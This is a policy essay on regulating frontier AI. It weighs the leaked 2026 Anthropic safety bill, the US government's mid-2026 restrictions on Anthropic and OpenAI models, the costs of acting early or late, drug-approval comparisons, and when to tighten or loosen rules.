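*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) offers an argument for concentrating on big firms. It simulates Han's race with a few firms competing against many others and most competing against only a few. Careless behaviour is much less common than when all firms are equally connected, and Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that a referee could influence the whole population through a minority of firms. That influence depends on firms copying whichever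 rivals do best, and a trailing firm that thinks it can win only by being different has little reason to copy a careful leader.

### A bill that critics called too weak

Efforts to keep a rule from being heavy-handed can also leave it too weak. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a bill under which the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

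The bill made it hard for the department to win such a case. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would also have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the bill did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model alone. In the break-even example, this is like having a judge count the $500 million but not the $25 billion. The comparison is a little unfair, because the department would have to prove a serious risk before winning anything. Even then, the judge would have no duty to weigh how serious the risk was.

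The word "imminent" could also make a company that tested less harder to stop, because the department would need strong evidence of imminent danger. The trailing company discussed earlier, whose quick tests suggested that its model could help someone make a biological weapon, wanted to skip the month of proper checks that might have supplied this evidence. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours, but evaluators could certify themselves, without the licence that the FRONTIER Act requires. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

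Hashim also criticises the bill for being rigid. It would have overridden state laws on frontier AI but never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe, so only Congress could have tightened the rules. This seems the bill's worst flaw, because it would have locked in weak rules while removing the state laws that could make up for them. A weak rule might be a sensible start if officials could strengthen it later.

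Hashim praises the bill's provisions on company security, models that escape containment, and automated research. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which he added that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted to see in law. Mowshowitz replies that when you circulate a bill, its contents are what you are asking for.

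Anthropic had good reason to fear arbitrary officials, since the government had forced it to withdraw two models in June. But Congress could protect companies from arbitrary treatment without making dangerous models so hard to stop. It could require written reasons, equal treatment of equally capable models and a quick appeal, and still tell the court to weigh the harm on both sides.

### Acting before the dangers are clear

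In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma in regulating new technology. Early on, a technology is easy to control, but nobody can predict its effects well enough to know what to control. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on it and it is hard to change.

The break-even example shows the harm in acting too early. Suppose officials design the 30-day review before anyone knows what to look for, and it catches only 5% of disasters instead of half. The review is then worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is above 20%. But waiting for a good test is also risky, because disasters can happen in the meantime.

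| Chance of disaster per model | Loss from imposing the bad review | Loss from having no review while waiting for the good one |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $425 million | $250 million |
| 10% | $250 million | $2 billion |

In this example, waiting becomes the worse mistake once the chance of disaster passes about 3.6%. Even if people agree about how good the tests are, whether they worry more about rules coming too early or too late will therefore depend on how likely they think disaster is.

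One answer is to regulate in steps. Amodei would start with transparency laws, which impose little burden and are useful even if nobody has predicted the dangers correctly. Once companies' reports reveal the dangers, the law can require outside testing for them, and then let the government block models that fail. Hassabis's plan similarly makes its tests compulsory only after they have proved reliable.

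State laws have moved roughly in this order. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Anthropic (2025) then endorsed SB 53, a transparency law that it said drew on lessons from SB 1047. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* describes how a later Illinois law, SB 315, kept the same transparency requirements and added outside audits of whether the largest companies follow their own safety policies. In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities had motivated her to support a federal bill, according to LawAI (2026).

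The weakness of this approach is that nothing forces anyone to take the next step. Reports can pile up while companies argue that the evidence isn't strong enough. Amodei himself worried in June 2026 that policymakers' early actions were at least a year behind the technology.

### What happened while Washington waited

The events of 2026 suggest a further objection. A government without rules may make them up as it goes instead of leaving companies alone.

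Trump had planned to sign an executive order on advanced AI on 21 May. He postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects" of it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other industry leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, writes that the White House had already invited top AI executives to the signing, and calls the postponed and signed versions nearly identical. The main change was the shorter period of government access.

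Trump's 2 June order gave officials 60 days to design the secret hacking test and a voluntary system for reviewing models. The order said this part did not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. The government intervened twice before the system was due on 1 August.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. It believed that officials had heard of a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the only demonstration it had seen exposed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find.

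That account comes from a company defending its product. Outsiders had no good way to check it because the government had not published the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). At the invented rate in the break-even example, those 18 days would have cost $300 million for one model.

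OpenAI's turn came on 25 June, after two White House offices had asked it to give GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. There were 20 partners, and Altman told staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer," according to Quartz (2026). The model fell below the level of hacking ability that OpenAI considers critical in the company's own tests. Fortune (2026) reports that in tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the model found the beginnings of an attack but didn't produce a working one.

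It was unclear whether OpenAI needed permission to release the model. Sources told Tom's Hardware that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had phoned Altman to warn him against a public release without approval. After CAISI had tested the model further, a source told Axios that OpenAI had approval. But a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI released the model on 9 July.

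The public hasn't seen the evidence behind these interventions, so they may have been justified. But they had most of the faults people fear in a heavy-handed rule. The companies didn't know the standard, the government treated them differently from each other, and nobody had set a deadline. Opponents of compulsory approval had kept it out of the executive order, but two companies still faced something close to it.

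Two cases under one president can't show that waiting always ends this way. A law wouldn't have guaranteed better treatment either, because a president could still misuse export controls. But the cases do show that the choice in 2026 was not simply between regulating companies and leaving them free.

They also suggest a way to ease Collingridge's dilemma. Congress could decide early who may stop a release, what evidence that person must give the company, how soon a decision is due and where to appeal. It doesn't need to know how to test for biological weapons to settle those questions, and it could leave the technical standard until the tests are better. An official with a temporary emergency power and a duty to explain its use would have less reason to rely on a power meant for something else.

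### The measured cost of slow drug approval

Drug regulation shows how a slow referee can delay new products. Amodei says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process. Much of that time goes on trials that a responsible company would run anyway, so regulation itself adds fewer years than that.

In 1992, the US Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies fees and use the money to hire more reviewers, who then had to meet deadlines. In a 2008 study, the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that getting drugs to patients sooner saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs approved under the faster system and later withdrawn for safety reasons cost at most about 56,000 years of life.

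The old delays were therefore doing damage, and the remedy was to hire more reviewers rather than drop the requirement for proof. An AI referee with too few engineers would also hold up safe models. The comparison has limits, because unlike a bad drug, which the FDA can take off the market, a model can't be recalled once people have downloaded its weights. One very large AI disaster could also outweigh the gains from many quick approvals, so the balance found for drugs may not hold for the most dangerous models.

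### When to tighten, loosen or end a rule

A referee that starts with light rules should say in advance what would make it change them. Otherwise every change becomes a fight between companies that gain from it and companies that lose. These triggers would suit the rules described above.

| Rule | Tighten it if | Loosen it if |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have a full review | A model below the threshold shows a dangerous ability | Models just above the threshold keep scoring far below the danger level |
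| Length of the review | Dangerous flaws keep turning up soon after release | Reviewers find almost nothing in the final week |
| Power to block a release | A serious accident follows a warning that the company ignored | Outside defences make the ability much less dangerous |
| List of dangers | Accident reports reveal a new kind of serious harm | Repeated tests show that a listed danger is not realistic |

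A run of clean reviews is a weaker reason to loosen a rule than it seems. In the break-even example, a model at the 2% limit has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that the review would catch. Even if every model were that dangerous, there would be a 90% chance that ten reviews in a row caught nothing. The chance of catching nothing would fall to 5% only after about 300 reviews, and the industry might need decades to produce that many frontier models.

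The referee would get an answer much sooner by counting serious flaws as well as likely disasters. If only one serious flaw in ten would lead to a disaster, the same review should find such a flaw in about 10% of models, and 29 clean reviews would be as informative as 300. The referee should therefore record every near miss, including those the developer fixes before release.

Changing a rule mid-race can also help one side. Suppose the referee adds a month of testing just after the leader has released its model. A firm that was six months behind is now seven months behind, and in the months-behind example its chance of winning falls from 11.9% to 8.8%. The leader would therefore have a strong incentive to ask for tougher rules right after its own release. The referee could remove most of this advantage by also applying the new test to released models and restricting any that fail.

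Scheduled reviews catch changes that the triggers miss. Anthropic proposes that, at least once a year, an agency reconsider which developers to cover, with advice from industry, universities and the public. Tests need more frequent review, because one that was difficult in January may be useless by summer. The agency could update its tests every few months, reconsider the thresholds each year and leave changes to its basic powers to Congress.

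An expiry clause goes further by ending a rule unless someone renews it. This suits detailed technical requirements, which soon go out of date and which companies may keep following long after they stop being useful. It is less suited to the basic power to examine a dangerous model. A company that disliked that power could lobby Congress to do nothing, and the power might lapse just as a trailing firm was about to release its most dangerous model.

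Any federal override of state law should expire no later than the federal duties that replace the state law. Pillsbury (2026) points out that the June 2026 House draft would have overridden some state AI laws only temporarily. Emergency orders against a single model need the shortest time limit. Under one of Anthropic's options, an order would end after a set period unless a court upheld it, so officials would have to produce their evidence while the model was still off the market.
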